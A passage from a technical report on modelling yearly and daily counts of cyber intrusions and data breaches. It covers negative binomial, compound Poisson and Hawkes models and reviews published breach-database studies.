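The varying-rate model gives the same distribution. At a fixed rate θ, a Poisson count has the generating function exp(θ(s − 1)). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives [1 − (m/k)(s − 1)]⁻ᵏ, and substituting p = m/(m + k) turns that into the expression above. Random Services, an online probability text, lists the result among the properties of the logarithmic distribution. Sadinle credits the link between the logarithmic, Poisson and negative binomial distributions to work that Quenouille published in 1949.

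In the example, p is 0.9, which gives 3.07 campaigns a year with an average of 3.91 victims each. About 39% of campaigns hit one firm, 18% hit two, and 9.5% hit ten or more. The campaign rate is not exactly 3 because the logarithmic distribution has only one parameter, p. The dispersion index determines p, which determines the average campaign size, and the rate is the mean of 12 victims a year divided by that size.

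The agreement between 3 and 3.07 is partly luck, because a mean and a variance do not determine the rest of a distribution. The next table compares the negative binomial with the version in which campaigns hit either one firm or twelve. Both have a mean of 12 and a variance of 120.

| Victims in a year | Independent intrusions | Campaigns of 1 or 12 | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 in a million | 5.0% | 4.6% |
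| 8 to 11 | 37% | 0.08% | 17% |
| 30 or more | 9 in a million | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| 50 or more | Negligible | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 or more | Negligible | 6 in 10 million | 7 in 100,000 |

The two clustered models give similar probabilities for a quiet year and for a year with 30 victims. Their probabilities for a year with 100 victims differ by a factor of about 100, and an insurer's solvency may depend on that probability.

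Even the negative binomial has a thin tail compared with the sizes of real campaigns. Under the logarithmic distribution with p = 0.9, each additional victim multiplies the probability by slightly less than 0.9, so the chance that a given campaign reaches 800 firms, as the Kaseya attack did, is about 1 in 10³⁹. A larger p would make such a campaign less unlikely, but it would also change the probabilities of all the small campaigns.

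### Why a good fit does not reveal the cause

A negative binomial may fit a sector's yearly totals very well because rates varied from year to year, or because campaigns brought victims in clusters whose sizes follow a logarithmic distribution. If the years are independent, yearly totals cannot distinguish these explanations, however many years are observed, because both models assign the same probability to every possible record of totals.

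Contagion leads to the same distribution too. The mathematician George Pólya proposed a model in which all individuals start out equal but each accident changes the chance of the next. For the example, the rate at a point t of the way through the year, after n intrusions, would be

(4/3 + n)/(1/9 + t)

The rate starts the year at 12 intrusions per year. An intrusion on the first morning would raise it to 21, while six months without one would lower it to about 2. The total for the year is again negative binomial, with mean 12 and variance 120. In a simpler version, the rate rises with each event and never falls. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, who modelled counts of illness, were concerned that the rate then grows without limit. In Pólya's version, the rate falls between events, which offsets the growth.

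William Feller studied this family of distributions in a paper abstracted in *Abstracts of Papers* (1943). In a later textbook, Feller (1968) recounts that researchers fitted Pólya's distribution to many kinds of data and took a good fit as a sign of contagion. Greenwood and Yule had already derived the same distribution by assuming no contagion, so a good fit was consistent with both contagion and its absence.

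Feller explains that past events can improve a prediction without causing later ones. If a sector's rate is fixed but unknown, a run of intrusions is evidence that the rate is high, so a forecaster should expect more of them. When the unknown rate has a gamma distribution, the formula above gives exactly the correct revised forecast. Feller calls this apparent dependence between events "spurious contagion". The forecast of 21 after an intrusion on the first morning would be right, but preventing that intrusion would not have prevented any of the others.

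Greenwood and Yule were more careful than Feller's account suggests. They also worked out a contagion model, in which a worker's risk changes after each accident, and wrote that contagion and varying rates were no doubt both at work. They had no convenient way to fit the general contagion model by hand, whereas they needed only the mean and variance to fit the varying-rate model.

They also warned that a good fit is easy to get. In one of their examples, 10,000 counts looked only moderately consistent with a Poisson rate of 0.1 chosen in advance, since a fit as bad or worse would arise by chance 32% of the time. When they estimated the rate from the same counts, as 0.1059, that figure rose to more than 90%.

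While studying accidents at Berkeley in the early 1950s, Jerzy Neyman and Grace Bates expected Pólya's model to give a very different distribution from the one that Greenwood and Yule had found. In *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, Neyman (1979) recalls their "little shock" when it gave the same one. The cause of this distribution mattered because employers were using accident records to screen applicants for hazardous jobs, and insurers were trying to use them to adjust premiums. Both practices work if people differ in their lasting risk. A cyber insurer that charges more after a claim makes the same assumption about firms.

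Neyman solved this by also counting accidents in a second year. The same method can be applied to many sectors whose counts in any one year follow the negative binomial in the example. If the counts vary because each sector has its own lasting rate, the expected count next year is about 37 for a sector with 40 victims this year and 1.2 for a sector with none. If they vary because of one-off campaigns, the expected count is 12 for both. It is also 12 for both if each sector gets a new, independent rate each year, so in that case a second year of counts cannot be used to distinguish varying rates from campaigns.

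A second year does not rule out every form of contagion either. The encyclopedia entry *Pólya-Lundberg Process* describes a process that is both a limit of contagion models and a Poisson process with a rate drawn from a gamma distribution. Extending the formula above to later years gives this process. The two descriptions imply the same distribution of event times as well as totals. Event times can still distinguish a lasting rate from contagion that fades within days, which is why the later Hawkes models use them.

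Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, proposed using minor accidents to predict severe ones, because in some jobs, such as flying, the first serious accident is often also the last. They assumed that each person's rate of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of their rate of severe ones, and admitted that this was a very strong assumption. Minor intrusions could help identify vulnerable firms in the same way, but only if the firms that attract petty criminals also attract capable attackers.

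*On the Compound and Generalized Poisson Distributions* (Cansado Maceda, 1948) exhibits an infinite class of distributions that, like the negative binomial, arise both from varying rates and from clusters. In the title's older terminology, "compound" means varying rates and "generalized" means clusters. Some authors still use these terms this way. For example, Long's *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process* derives the distribution from varying rates, whereas most insurance writers use "compound Poisson" for clusters.

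Some cluster sizes produce a recognizable pattern in yearly totals. If campaigns hit either one firm or twelve, yearly counts bunch just above multiples of twelve, more tightly than any mixture of Poisson counts could. Fewer than one year in a thousand would then have between 8 and 11 victims, compared with one in six under the negative binomial. But a ten-year record is too short to test for this pattern reliably, because the negative binomial also has about a 16% chance of producing no such year in a decade. Real cluster sizes are also much less regular than in this example.

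*Accident Proneness* (Kemp and Kemp, 2005) reviews five competing models of accidents and concludes that attempts to identify the right one, in order to reduce accidents, had been largely ineffective. Intrusion analysts have one advantage, which is that they can sometimes investigate who carried out an intrusion and how. In the example, they would find about three campaigns a year if clustering causes the overdispersion, and about twelve unrelated intrusions a year if it does not.

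### The error in an estimated rate

In the invented sector, the average of ten yearly counts has a variance of 120/10 = 12, so its standard error is about 3.5 victims a year, or 29% of the mean. The Poisson formula gives a variance of 12/10 = 1.2 and a standard error of 1.1, or 9%. Reducing the true standard error to 9% of the mean would take a hundred years of data from a sector that stayed the same.

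A ten-year record contains about 120 victims but only about 30 campaigns. If all campaigns were the same size, the estimated rate would have a standard error of 1/√30, or 18%. Unequal campaign sizes raise the error to 29%, so the 120 victims give about as much information about the rate as 12 independent ones would.

The usual corrections work reasonably well when a record contains many campaigns and none of them dominates. They fail if the sector in the example also has, once in fifty years on average, a campaign that reaches 1,000 firms. This raises the yearly mean from 12 to 32 and the variance from 120 to 20,120, but about 82% of ten-year records contain no such campaign and look just like records from the original sector.

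The simplest correction is the quasi-Poisson method, which keeps the Poisson estimate of the rate but multiplies its standard error by the square root of the estimated dispersion index. With an index of 10, it multiplies the 9% standard error by 3.16 to give the correct 29%. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Modeling count data* lists this method and negative binomial regression as the two common remedies. It also states that overdispersion biases the estimates themselves, but overdispersion does not bias a simple average of yearly counts.

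The weak point of the quasi-Poisson method is the dispersion index, which the analyst must estimate from the same short record. If the counts are negative binomial and the true variance is 120, a variance estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 98. The method fails when the model includes the 1,000-firm campaign. The true mean is then 32 victims a year, but most decades would give an estimate of about 12, plus or minus 3.5. A decade with one such campaign would give about 112, plus or minus 100.

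Fitting a negative binomial instead gives a whole distribution, including the chance of a very bad year, but the single parameter k then has to describe both ordinary and giant campaigns. A mean of 32 and a variance of 20,120 require k to be about 0.05, which implies a 72% chance of a year without victims. The true chance is still about 5%, because ordinary campaigns arrive as often as before.

Analysts have also had the least guidance for very small values of k. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, noted that most work on estimating k had concentrated on values of 1 or more and had seldom checked whether the confidence intervals were accurate. *Counting on a miracle*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, used simulated data to show that negative binomial regression can give misleading estimates and inferences when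 the overdispersion does not have the form the model assumes. It also found that the overwhelming majority of studies of counts in leading sociology journals used the method.

Another remedy requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The analyst lists the campaigns in the record, draws a new list from it at random with replacement, recalculates the yearly rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. The number of campaigns drawn should vary as a Poisson count, because the record could easily have contained 25 or 35 campaigns rather than 30. The analyst must draw whole campaigns, because drawing the 120 victims one at a time would treat them as independent and again give a standard error of 9%.

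This kind of resampling can never produce a campaign larger than the largest in the record. It is also unstable when one campaign dominates. If a decade contains 30 ordinary campaigns and one that reached 1,000 firms, about 37% of the new lists omit the large campaign, another 37% include it once, and the rest include it twice or more. The estimated rate is roughly 12 a year if the list omits it, 112 if it appears once, and 212 if it appears twice. This wide spread reflects how little the analyst knows, but it depends almost entirely on a single event.

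When there are few campaigns, the results also depend on how the analyst divides intrusions into campaigns. For example, treating the eleven Exchange campaigns as separate would make the standard error too small.

The remaining option is to count campaigns and model their sizes separately. In the example, ten years of data give the campaign rate to within 18% and the average size to within 22%. The combined error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, is the same 29%. Splitting the problem improves the estimate only if the analyst adds size data from elsewhere. With 300 comparable campaigns from other sectors, the error in the average size would fall to 7% and the combined error to about 20%.

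The borrowed sizes depend heavily on what counts as "comparable". A supplier to hospitals and a supplier to software firms may have very different numbers of customers. Public collections also favour large incidents, which would make the borrowed sizes too big. Campaigns may also cluster, for example when news of one flaw leads attackers to look for similar ones. In that case, 18% is too small an error even for the campaign rate.

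### When the variance of cluster size is not finite

All the formulas so far require E[X²] to be finite, and for some heavy-tailed distributions it isn't. Suppose campaign size is continuous with a minimum of 1, and the chance of a campaign reaching at least x firms is x^(−4/3). Each doubling of x cuts that chance to about 40% of what it was. The average is still 4 firms per campaign, but the average squared size is infinite, so the yearly count has no finite variance and no true dispersion index to estimate.

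Any actual record still has a finite variance, and an analyst who calculated it would notice nothing wrong, but the variance would tend to grow as the record got longer. Over ten years, or 30 campaigns, the largest campaign would typically reach about 17 firms. Over a hundred years it would reach about 95, and over a thousand years about 530.

About 39% of expected victims are in campaigns of more than 17 firms. A ten-year record in which the largest campaign had 17 victims would therefore suggest an average campaign size of about 3, when the true average is 4. Halving the error in the average also takes sixteen times as much data, instead of the usual four.

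The quasi-Poisson method then rescales the standard error by an index that does not converge as the record grows. Resampling whole campaigns also fails, even with a long record, because the few largest campaigns always strongly influence the average and their sizes vary enormously from one record to the next. Counting campaigns separately still works for estimating the campaign rate. Only the sizes remain a problem, and for those the analyst has to choose a tail distribution and justify the choice.

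In practice, no campaign can reach more firms than use the product it exploits, so the variance is always finite, but the forecast variance depends mostly on the maximum campaign size the forecaster assumes. In this example, raising that maximum from 1,000 to 100,000 firms increases the yearly mean only from 11.1 to 11.8, but increases the variance from about 900 to about 19,400.

The chance of a campaign above a stated size is a better figure to report because it depends much less on the limit. With this heavy tail and three campaigns a year, the annual chance of at least one campaign of 100 or more firms is about 0.6%. With the logarithmic size distribution behind the negative binomial, which has nearly the same average, that chance is about 3 in a million.

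## Breach databases and the distribution of incident counts

Several research groups have fitted these models to public records of data breaches. Most of the counts are overdispersed, but a few are close to Poisson. The amount of overdispersion depends on what the researchers counted, which date they used and how long each period was.

### Daily counts of disclosed breaches

The best-known study is *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016). It used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list of US breaches that became public between January 2005 and September 2015. The list contained 4,571 breaches, and the study analyzed the 2,253 with a listed number of exposed records. These averaged about 0.58 a day. Most days had none, and few had more than two.

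They compared the daily counts with several distributions, using a test based on the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative frequencies. If the counts had come from the fitted Poisson distribution, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they found would be 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The corresponding probability for the negative binomial was 0.99.

The rejection of the Poisson distribution is much more informative than the close fit of the negative binomial. The researchers estimated the negative binomial's parameters from the same counts they tested it on, which makes a close fit easier to get, as Greenwood and Yule found with their own examples. The second figure also does not mean that the negative binomial is 99% likely to be correct.

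Edwards and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was a mixture of rates, with different organisations and attackers each having their own. They suggested that each type of breach might occur at a different constant rate, but that does not work because the daily total would still be Poisson. The rates would have to change from day to day, for example because some attackers are only active in certain weeks.

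Their other explanation was that organisations choose when to announce a breach. A company that wants little press coverage might wait for a Friday or the day before a holiday. Announcements would then cluster even if the breaches were independent.

The working week alone could be enough to rule out a Poisson distribution for daily breach counts. Suppose nobody announced breaches at weekends and announcements were otherwise independent. The rate would be about 0.81 per day on weekdays and zero at weekends, which gives the daily counts a dispersion index of 1.23. In a record of about 3,900 days, that is ten standard errors above the Poisson value of 1.

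The researchers also divided the breaches into malicious ones, such as hacking and card fraud, and negligent ones, such as lost laptops and accidental publication. Negligent breaches were nearly twice as common. The negative binomial fitted the daily counts of both groups, even though lost laptops are not linked by a campaign. This distribution can fit counts that are nearly Poisson, so the good fit doesn't show how strongly the negligent breaches clustered. If they clustered about as much as the malicious ones, attackers probably did not cause most of the overdispersion in this database.

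### Differences between organisations

A security provider can count intrusions that never become public. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (Leslie, Harang and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a company that monitored the networks of 41 organisations over several months. Each intrusion is a case where malware reached a client's computers and an analyst detected and confirmed its activity. Some clients had no intrusions, and one had 149.

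The researchers, at the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to predict each client's count from its internet traffic, the size of its network, its breaches of security policy and how closely it resembled a university. They then measured the remaining overdispersion with a ratio that, like the dispersion index, should be close to 1 for a well-fitting Poisson model. The ratio was 3.0 with all the predictors. It rose to 5.0 when they removed the predictors for type of organisation, and to 6.6 when they also removed network size and the number of research publications.

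Known differences between clients accounted for a good part of the variation. In one version of the model, each additional policy violation was associated with about 24% more intrusions. Educational institutions had about 14 times as many intrusions as otherwise similar ordinary organisations, but there were only two of them. The provider's analysts reported both the violations and the intrusions, so the number of violations may also partly reflect how closely they watched a client.

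It is less clear whether the negative binomial improved on the Poisson model. With k = 100, which makes the two models almost identical for small counts, the difference in fit was not statistically significant. With k of about 0.76, the negative binomial removed the remaining overdispersion but fitted poorly for the two clients with unusually heavy internet traffic. Leslie and colleagues suspected that one process determined whether a client had any intrusions and another determined how many. With 14 coefficients and 41 clients, there was too little data to fit a much more elaborate model.

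These figures describe variation between firms within one period, so they are little help in estimating how a sector's total varies from year to year. An insurer could use them to charge a university more than a bakery, but to set its reserves, it needs to know whether many clients have bad years at the same time.

### Rates that change over time

Ignoring a steady trend also produces overdispersion. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examines half-yearly counts of US hacking breaches from January 2005 to September 2017. Hacks that exposed more than 10,000 records became about 8% more frequent each year, and those that exposed more than a million about 19%. The counts still varied around these trends roughly as a negative binomial distribution predicts.

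Growth of 8% a year multiplies the rate by about 2.7 over that period. If the counts were otherwise Poisson and averaged 20 per half-year, an analyst who treated the rate as constant would find a dispersion index of about 2.6, even if no two breaches were related.

Edwards and colleagues found no trend in the frequency of either malicious or negligent breaches. Their result and the previous one can both be right, because Edwards and colleagues included many small breaches, while the previous result concerns only large hacks. The two results also cover slightly different periods.

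In her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Statistical Modeling of Cyber Risks and Analysis of Data Breaches*, Sun (2024) tried to separate changes over time from differences between kinds of breach. She used 8,095 breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse between 2001 and 2018, and counted them by quarter for each combination of breach type, organisation type and US region.

| Organisations | Mean per combination and quarter | Variance | Dispersion index |
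|---|---|---|---|
| Non-medical | 2.28 | 6.01 | 2.6 |
| Medical | 4.76 | 22.27 | 4.7 |

For both groups, the negative binomial fitted much better than the Poisson, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Sun also tried a version that allows for extra zeros, but for non-medical organisations it scored about 200 points worse than the ordinary negative binomial. The ordinary version is a special case with one parameter fewer, so the extended version should score at most 2 points worse. The fitting software probably stopped too early. This does not affect the comparison with the Poisson.

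The indices in the table combine differences between categories with changes over time. External attacks on businesses in the South may be more common than insider theft from schools in the Midwest, and the count in every category may also change from quarter to quarter. Sun's full model therefore has a separate set of coefficients for each quarter, drawn from a common normal distribution, so the effect of being a business, for instance, can be larger in one quarter than in the next. A smooth curve represents the long-term trend, and a negative binomial distribution accounts for the remaining variation.

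The model also includes the average number of records exposed per breach, because quarters with many breaches tended to have larger ones. The model does not identify the reason for this association.

The main figure missing from the data is the number of organisations at risk. If more hospitals start to keep electronic records, the number of hospital breaches can rise while the risk to each hospital stays the same. Sun did not have this figure, and so could not separate growth in the number of targets from growth in the risk to each.

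### Busy months and quiet months

Some changes in the rate last for months without forming a long-term trend. Shim, Kim and Choi (2020), in *Volatility clustering in data breach counts*, found overdispersion in monthly US breach counts from the Identity Theft Resource Center for 2006 to 2015. They removed the trend first, so steady growth should not explain it.

| Sector | Mean per month | Dispersion index | Probability of so poor a fit if Poisson |
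|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance | 3.4 | 1.59 | 0.003 |
| Business | 22.2 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| Education | 8.6 | 0.78 | 0.054 |
| Government and military | 7.5 | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| Medical | 24.7 | 1.99 | 0.038 |
| All sectors | 58.6 | 2.50 | Below 0.001 |

If counts were Poisson, 95% of 120-month records would have a dispersion index between about 0.76 and 1.27. The indices for business, education and government are all within that range. Overdispersion is therefore common in breach counts but not universal, at least for single sectors counted by month.

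A changing rate could by itself produce the overall index of 2.50 if the rate's standard deviation were only about 16% of its mean. Campaigns could produce the same index if the average victim belonged to a campaign with 2.5 recorded victims, all in the same month.

Shim and colleagues next fitted a model in which the expected count depends on the previous month's actual and expected counts. It is an integer-valued version of GARCH, which economists use to model calm and turbulent periods in financial markets. Persistence is a measure of how slowly a busy spell fades, and values near 1 mean very slowly. In the best-fitting models, persistence was 0.93 for all sectors together and 0.96 for finance, but only 0.38 for medical organisations and 0.20 for government.

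Once the expected count could change in this way, a Poisson distribution around it was enough for four of the five sectors, but the medical counts and the overall total still needed a negative binomial. Finance was one of the four even though its raw counts were clearly overdispersed, so a slowly changing rate is a plausible explanation for its index of 1.59. However, the negative binomial fit the finance counts almost as well.

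The researchers suggested that the dependence on past months might reflect contagion or the habits of attackers, who may keep returning to the same industry. They also tested whether stock market returns and volatility predicted breaches. The best predictors used market data from 8, 13 or 22 months earlier and improved the fit only marginally. With so many lags to choose from, an improvement this small could easily be due to chance.

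### Sectors that rise and fall together

The total was more overdispersed than any of the five sectors. If the sectors had been independent, the variance of the total would have been the sum of the five variances, about 95. It was 147, so roughly a third of the variance came from sectors having busy months at the same time. This share is approximate because, after the trend adjustment, the sectors' means no longer add up exactly to the overall mean.

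Finance and business had the most strongly correlated monthly counts, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between government and medical organisations was 0.33, and education had a correlation of about 0.29 with both finance and business. The other pairs had no clear relationship.

When Shim and colleagues added the business sector's count to the model for finance, persistence in finance fell from 0.96 to 0.46. Adding the finance count to the model for business reduced persistence in business from 0.93 to 0.21. Much of each sector's apparent persistence therefore came from movement it shared with the other sector.

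They suggest that the link may arise because attackers target several industries in the same month (a shared cause) or use information stolen in one breach to commit another (contagion). A change in how the Center collected its reports could also have affected several sectors at once.

*Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) takes a more general approach, modeling several kinds of breach jointly with a multivariate negative binomial model of cyber attacks. Researchers have fitted a model of this family to weekly Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts from 2005 to 2019. In these models, the expected number of hacks next week can depend on both hacks and other breaches this week. A shared random factor can also raise the counts of several types in the same week.

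For an insurer, the shared factor matters most, because it limits how much covering a variety of firms can reduce risk. But the factor is only a number that makes the counts move together, and it could represent a campaign, a change in the law or a busy period for several unrelated groups of attackers.

### The date an incident is counted under

Researchers who use Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data generally count breaches by the date they became public. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, point out that the organisation's public archive did not include when breaches occurred. They instead used the registers of eight US states that publish both dates. Sun's thesis refers to an "incident date", but her data come from the same organisation, so this is presumably also the date of disclosure.

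Disclosure delays do not create overdispersion on their own. If intrusions occur as a Poisson process and each becomes public after an independent delay, the disclosures are also a Poisson process. Overdispersion arises when something makes many disclosures coincide, such as a deadline, a supplier notifying all its customers, or a journalist looking into several old cases.

Independent delays in disclosure can also hide a campaign. In the Cyentia Institute's data on multi-party incidents, half of the affected firms became involved within 151 days. If disclosures followed that pattern, a campaign that compromised forty firms on one day would add only about four incidents a month to a count by disclosure date over the first five months. A count by intrusion date would put all forty in the same month.

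The clearest comparison of dates comes from incidents involving autonomous vehicles, not cyber intrusions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analysed 75 such incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. When they counted the incidents by the month in which they happened, the mean was 0.62 and the variance 0.75, giving a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.2. The negative binomial did not fit meaningfully better than the Poisson, and a ratio of 1.2 over 128 months is consistent with chance.

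In their earlier analysis by report date, the counts were more overdispersed, but they do not say by how much. Elsewhere in the paper they mention variances 12 to 14 times the mean, without specifying which dates those figures use. Such high ratios could come from counting media reports instead of incidents. The 75 incidents produced 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. If all the reports about an incident appeared in the same month, the compound Poisson formula would give the report counts an index of at least 7.5, even if the incidents were independent.

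Factors other than the date also matter. Abraham and colleagues found an equivalent ratio of 1.85 in their data on 296 deepfake incidents, after adjusting for media attention, the availability of deepfake tools and the trend over time. They attribute this to incidents that go viral, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024.

They also compared their vehicle incidents, which came from a database of media coverage, with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Much breach data also comes from legally required notices, so it may be more reliable than media coverage, but there is no complete record of intrusions to check it against.

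### The length of the counting period

An index from daily counts is not comparable with one from quarterly counts, because the effect of period length on the index depends on the kind of clustering. The table gives the expected index for three invented processes, each averaging 0.58 breaches a day, as in the data of Edwards and colleagues. In the first, nobody discloses breaches at weekends. In the second, 13% of campaigns hit two firms, which disclose on the same day, and the rest hit one. In the third, the rate is constant within each year but varies between years, with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean.

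| Counting period | No weekend disclosures | Some campaigns hit two firms | Rate varies between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| One week | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| Four weeks | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.6 |
| Thirteen weeks | 1.00 | 1.23 | 3.1 |
| Fifty-two weeks | 1.00 | 1.23 | 9.4 |

The effect of weekends disappears when the counting period is a whole number of weeks. Campaigns produce the same index for every period if all the victims disclose together. If their disclosures are spread over a year, the index is low for short periods and rises for longer ones. A slowly changing rate has almost no effect on the index for daily counts but dominates it for yearly counts.

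Recalculating the index for several periods could therefore be informative. The monthly index of 2.50 for all sectors suggests that weekends and Friday announcements cannot be the whole explanation, although it comes from a different database. A serious limit of this method is that a campaign whose victims disclose slowly looks much like a period with a high rate.

### How a database records a campaign

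In 2017 intruders breached a hotel reservation system run by Sabre, a travel technology company. According to Avanzi and colleagues, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded this as one event under Sabre's name. The state registers recorded a separate breach for each affected company, because each had to notify the authorities itself.

This choice can remove the clustering completely. In the invented sector B at the start, the index was 12.7 for victims and 1.0 for campaigns. A database that records each supplier breach once is much closer to a count of campaigns, so any overdispersion in it probably comes mostly from something other than shared suppliers. It would still list the victims of the Exchange attacks separately, since no supplier linked them.

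Avanzi and colleagues argue that insurers should count every affected firm, since one breach at a supplier can lead to many claims. That is the right count for estimating losses. But unless each entry also identifies the supplier, an analyst who sees forty breaches in a month cannot tell whether they share a cause.

Changes in reporting laws also affect breach counts. From January 2012, California required organisations to notify its attorney general of breaches affecting more than 500 residents. California's register supplies almost 10% of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's archive, so the rule could have raised the national count without any change in attackers' behaviour. In Australia, notifications rose by 712% in the first year after reporting became mandatory.

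The rules also differ between states. Indiana requires notice of every breach that affects a resident, while Washington requires it only when a breach affects more than 500. As a result, 7% of the breaches in Indiana's register affect more than 500 state residents, compared with 90% in Washington's. A national total that combines the two registers is hard to interpret, especially if the states introduced their rules at different times.

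To avoid these problems, Avanzi and colleagues analysed each state separately and used only years after its reporting rule took effect. They grouped breaches by the quarter in which they occurred and estimated how many had not yet been reported. The numbers of large and small breaches were both fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. Reporting delays were also getting longer, so without this estimate the counts for the latest quarters would be too low.

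### How much of the overdispersion comes from campaigns

The studies measure different kinds of variation, and each has at least one plausible explanation that does not involve campaigns.

| Study | Compares | Dispersion | Explanations other than campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | Days | Poisson rejected | Timing of announcements, changing rates |
| Leslie and colleagues | 41 organisations | 3.0 after adjustment | Unmeasured differences between firms |
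| Sun | Quarters and kinds of breach | 2.6 and 4.7 | Trends, differences between categories |
| Shim and colleagues | Months | 2.5 for all sectors | Changing rates, changes in reporting |
| Abraham and colleagues, vehicles | Months | 1.2 | Chance |

These results are good evidence against a constant-rate Poisson model of total breach counts, but weak evidence about campaigns, because a good negative binomial fit does not show what caused the overdispersion.

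They also do not put an upper limit on the role of campaigns. Databases that list a supplier breach once leave out most of its victims, and slow disclosure spreads the rest over many months. The true index for organisations compromised in a given month could be much higher than 2.5.

The most useful addition to these databases would be a label for the campaign behind each breach, where investigators know it. Analysts could then calculate the index for both campaigns and victims from the same records. The Identity Theft Resource Center's series on supply chain attacks comes closest to providing this, but it has only five full years of data and leaves out campaigns without a common supplier.

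## Event-time studies and self-exciting Hawkes models

Monthly and quarterly totals discard the spacing of events within each period. The dates of individual events preserve that spacing, which helps distinguish contagion from a lasting high rate. Contagion should produce bursts that begin with one intrusion and then fade, while a lasting high rate should not. The standard model of such bursts is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Researchers have fitted it to firewall logs, breach notices and a public list of cyber attacks. They found bursts, but much of what looks like contagion could come from shared causes or a changing background rate.

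### The rate after an intrusion

In a Hawkes process, the rate of events at time t, also known as the intensity, is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

The sum runs over all earlier events, and tᵢ is the time of each one. The background rate μ is the rate of events that no earlier event triggered. The kernel φ gives the rate that an event adds after a given delay. If φ is zero, the process is an ordinary Poisson process.

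The most common kernel is exponential, φ(u) = a exp(−bu). Each event immediately raises the rate by a, and this increase halves every 0.69/b units of time. The branching ratio n, the area under the kernel, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. For the exponential kernel, n = a/b.

Suppose a sector has a background rate of 3.8 intrusions a year, a branching ratio of 0.68, and an average delay of ten days between an intrusion and those it triggers. An intrusion in a quiet period raises the rate from 3.8 to about 29 a year. Without another intrusion, the rate falls to 13 after ten days and to 5 after thirty. A second intrusion would add about 25 a year to the rate at that time.

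### Intrusions as family trees

In 1974 Hawkes and David Oakes showed that this process is equivalent to a collection of family trees. Background events arrive as a Poisson process. Each has a Poisson number of "children" with mean n, at delays that follow the shape of the kernel, and every child has children of its own in the same way. A background event therefore has n children on average, n² grandchildren, and so on, and the mean cluster size is

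1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

The long-run rate of events is μ/(1 − n).

Over any period much longer than a cluster lasts, a Hawkes process is therefore a compound Poisson model, and its dispersion index is E[X²]/E[X], where X is the cluster size. X equals 1 plus the sizes of the clusters that the first event's children start. The number of children is Poisson with mean n, so the variance of X is nE[X²]. The variance also equals E[X²] − 1/(1 − n)², because the mean of X is 1/(1 − n). Setting the two expressions equal gives E[X²] = 1/(1 − n)³, and dividing by the mean gives a dispersion index of 1/(1 − n)².

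| Branching ratio | Mean cluster size | Long-run dispersion index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.61 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.68 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 |

A small error in n hardly matters when n is near zero but matters a lot when n is near 1. At n = 1, the mean cluster size is infinite. Above 1, some clusters never end and the rate grows exponentially, which could not last long in any real sector.

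In the invented sector with 12 victims a year and a variance of 120, an index of 10 requires an n of about 0.68 and a background rate of about 3.8 a year. About half of the clusters then contain a single intrusion, and 6% contain ten or more. If clusters are brief, the chance of a year without victims is about 2%, compared with about 5% in the earlier campaign models, because clusters are smaller and start more often. The chance of 100 or more victims in a year is about 2 in 10,000, over three times as high as with the negative binomial.

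Slow contagion would be hard to see in yearly totals. The yearly counts have an index of 9.2 if the average delay between parent and child is ten days, but only 4.9 if it is three months, because many family trees then span more than one year.

The model can also track several firms at once. Awiszus and colleagues describe a version with separate kernels for an intrusion's effect on the same policyholder and on others. The branching ratio then becomes a table of numbers, one for each pair of firms. Suppose there are two firms, and each intrusion triggers an average of 0.4 more at the same firm and 0.2 at the other. The total branching ratio is 0.6, and a family tree has 2.5 intrusions on average, 0.6 of them at the firm that was not hit first. The total count would look the same if each intrusion triggered 0.6 at the same firm and none at the other, so we cannot tell from a branching ratio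 fitted to a sector's total whether firms are likely to be compromised together. A table for a hundred firms would need 10,000 kernels, far too many to estimate from any public record.

### Firewall logs and breach notices

*Contagion in Cybersecurity Attacks*, by Baldwin, Gheyas and colleagues, was an early application to attack data. It used daily counts for ten network services between January 2003 and February 2011 from DShield, a project that pools firewall logs from volunteer companies. The logs averaged 2.8 million events a day for ssh, a service for logging in to computers remotely. These events are mostly scans and attempts rather than successful intrusions, and the researchers did not filter out false alarms.

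In their model, the volume of attacks on each service drifts up and down and occasionally jumps. The jumps follow a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel, so a jump on one service can make jumps on all ten more likely. They estimated the parameters by matching the model's mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis to those of the data.

The background rate of jumps was about 0.11 for every service. On the same scale, the extra rate remaining one day after a jump ranged from 0.0085 for outgoing email to 0.15 for secure web servers and 0.17 for Oracle databases. These values were statistically significant, but they are not branching ratios. Calculating those would require knowing the size of each increase and its decay rate separately.

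The links between services were stronger than the raw data suggested. Daily attacks on ssh and on IMAP, an email service, had a correlation of only 0.12, but their entry in the normalised contagion table was 0.95. A single pattern linking all the services accounted for 79% of the table's variation. Baldwin and colleagues took this as strong evidence of contagion between services.

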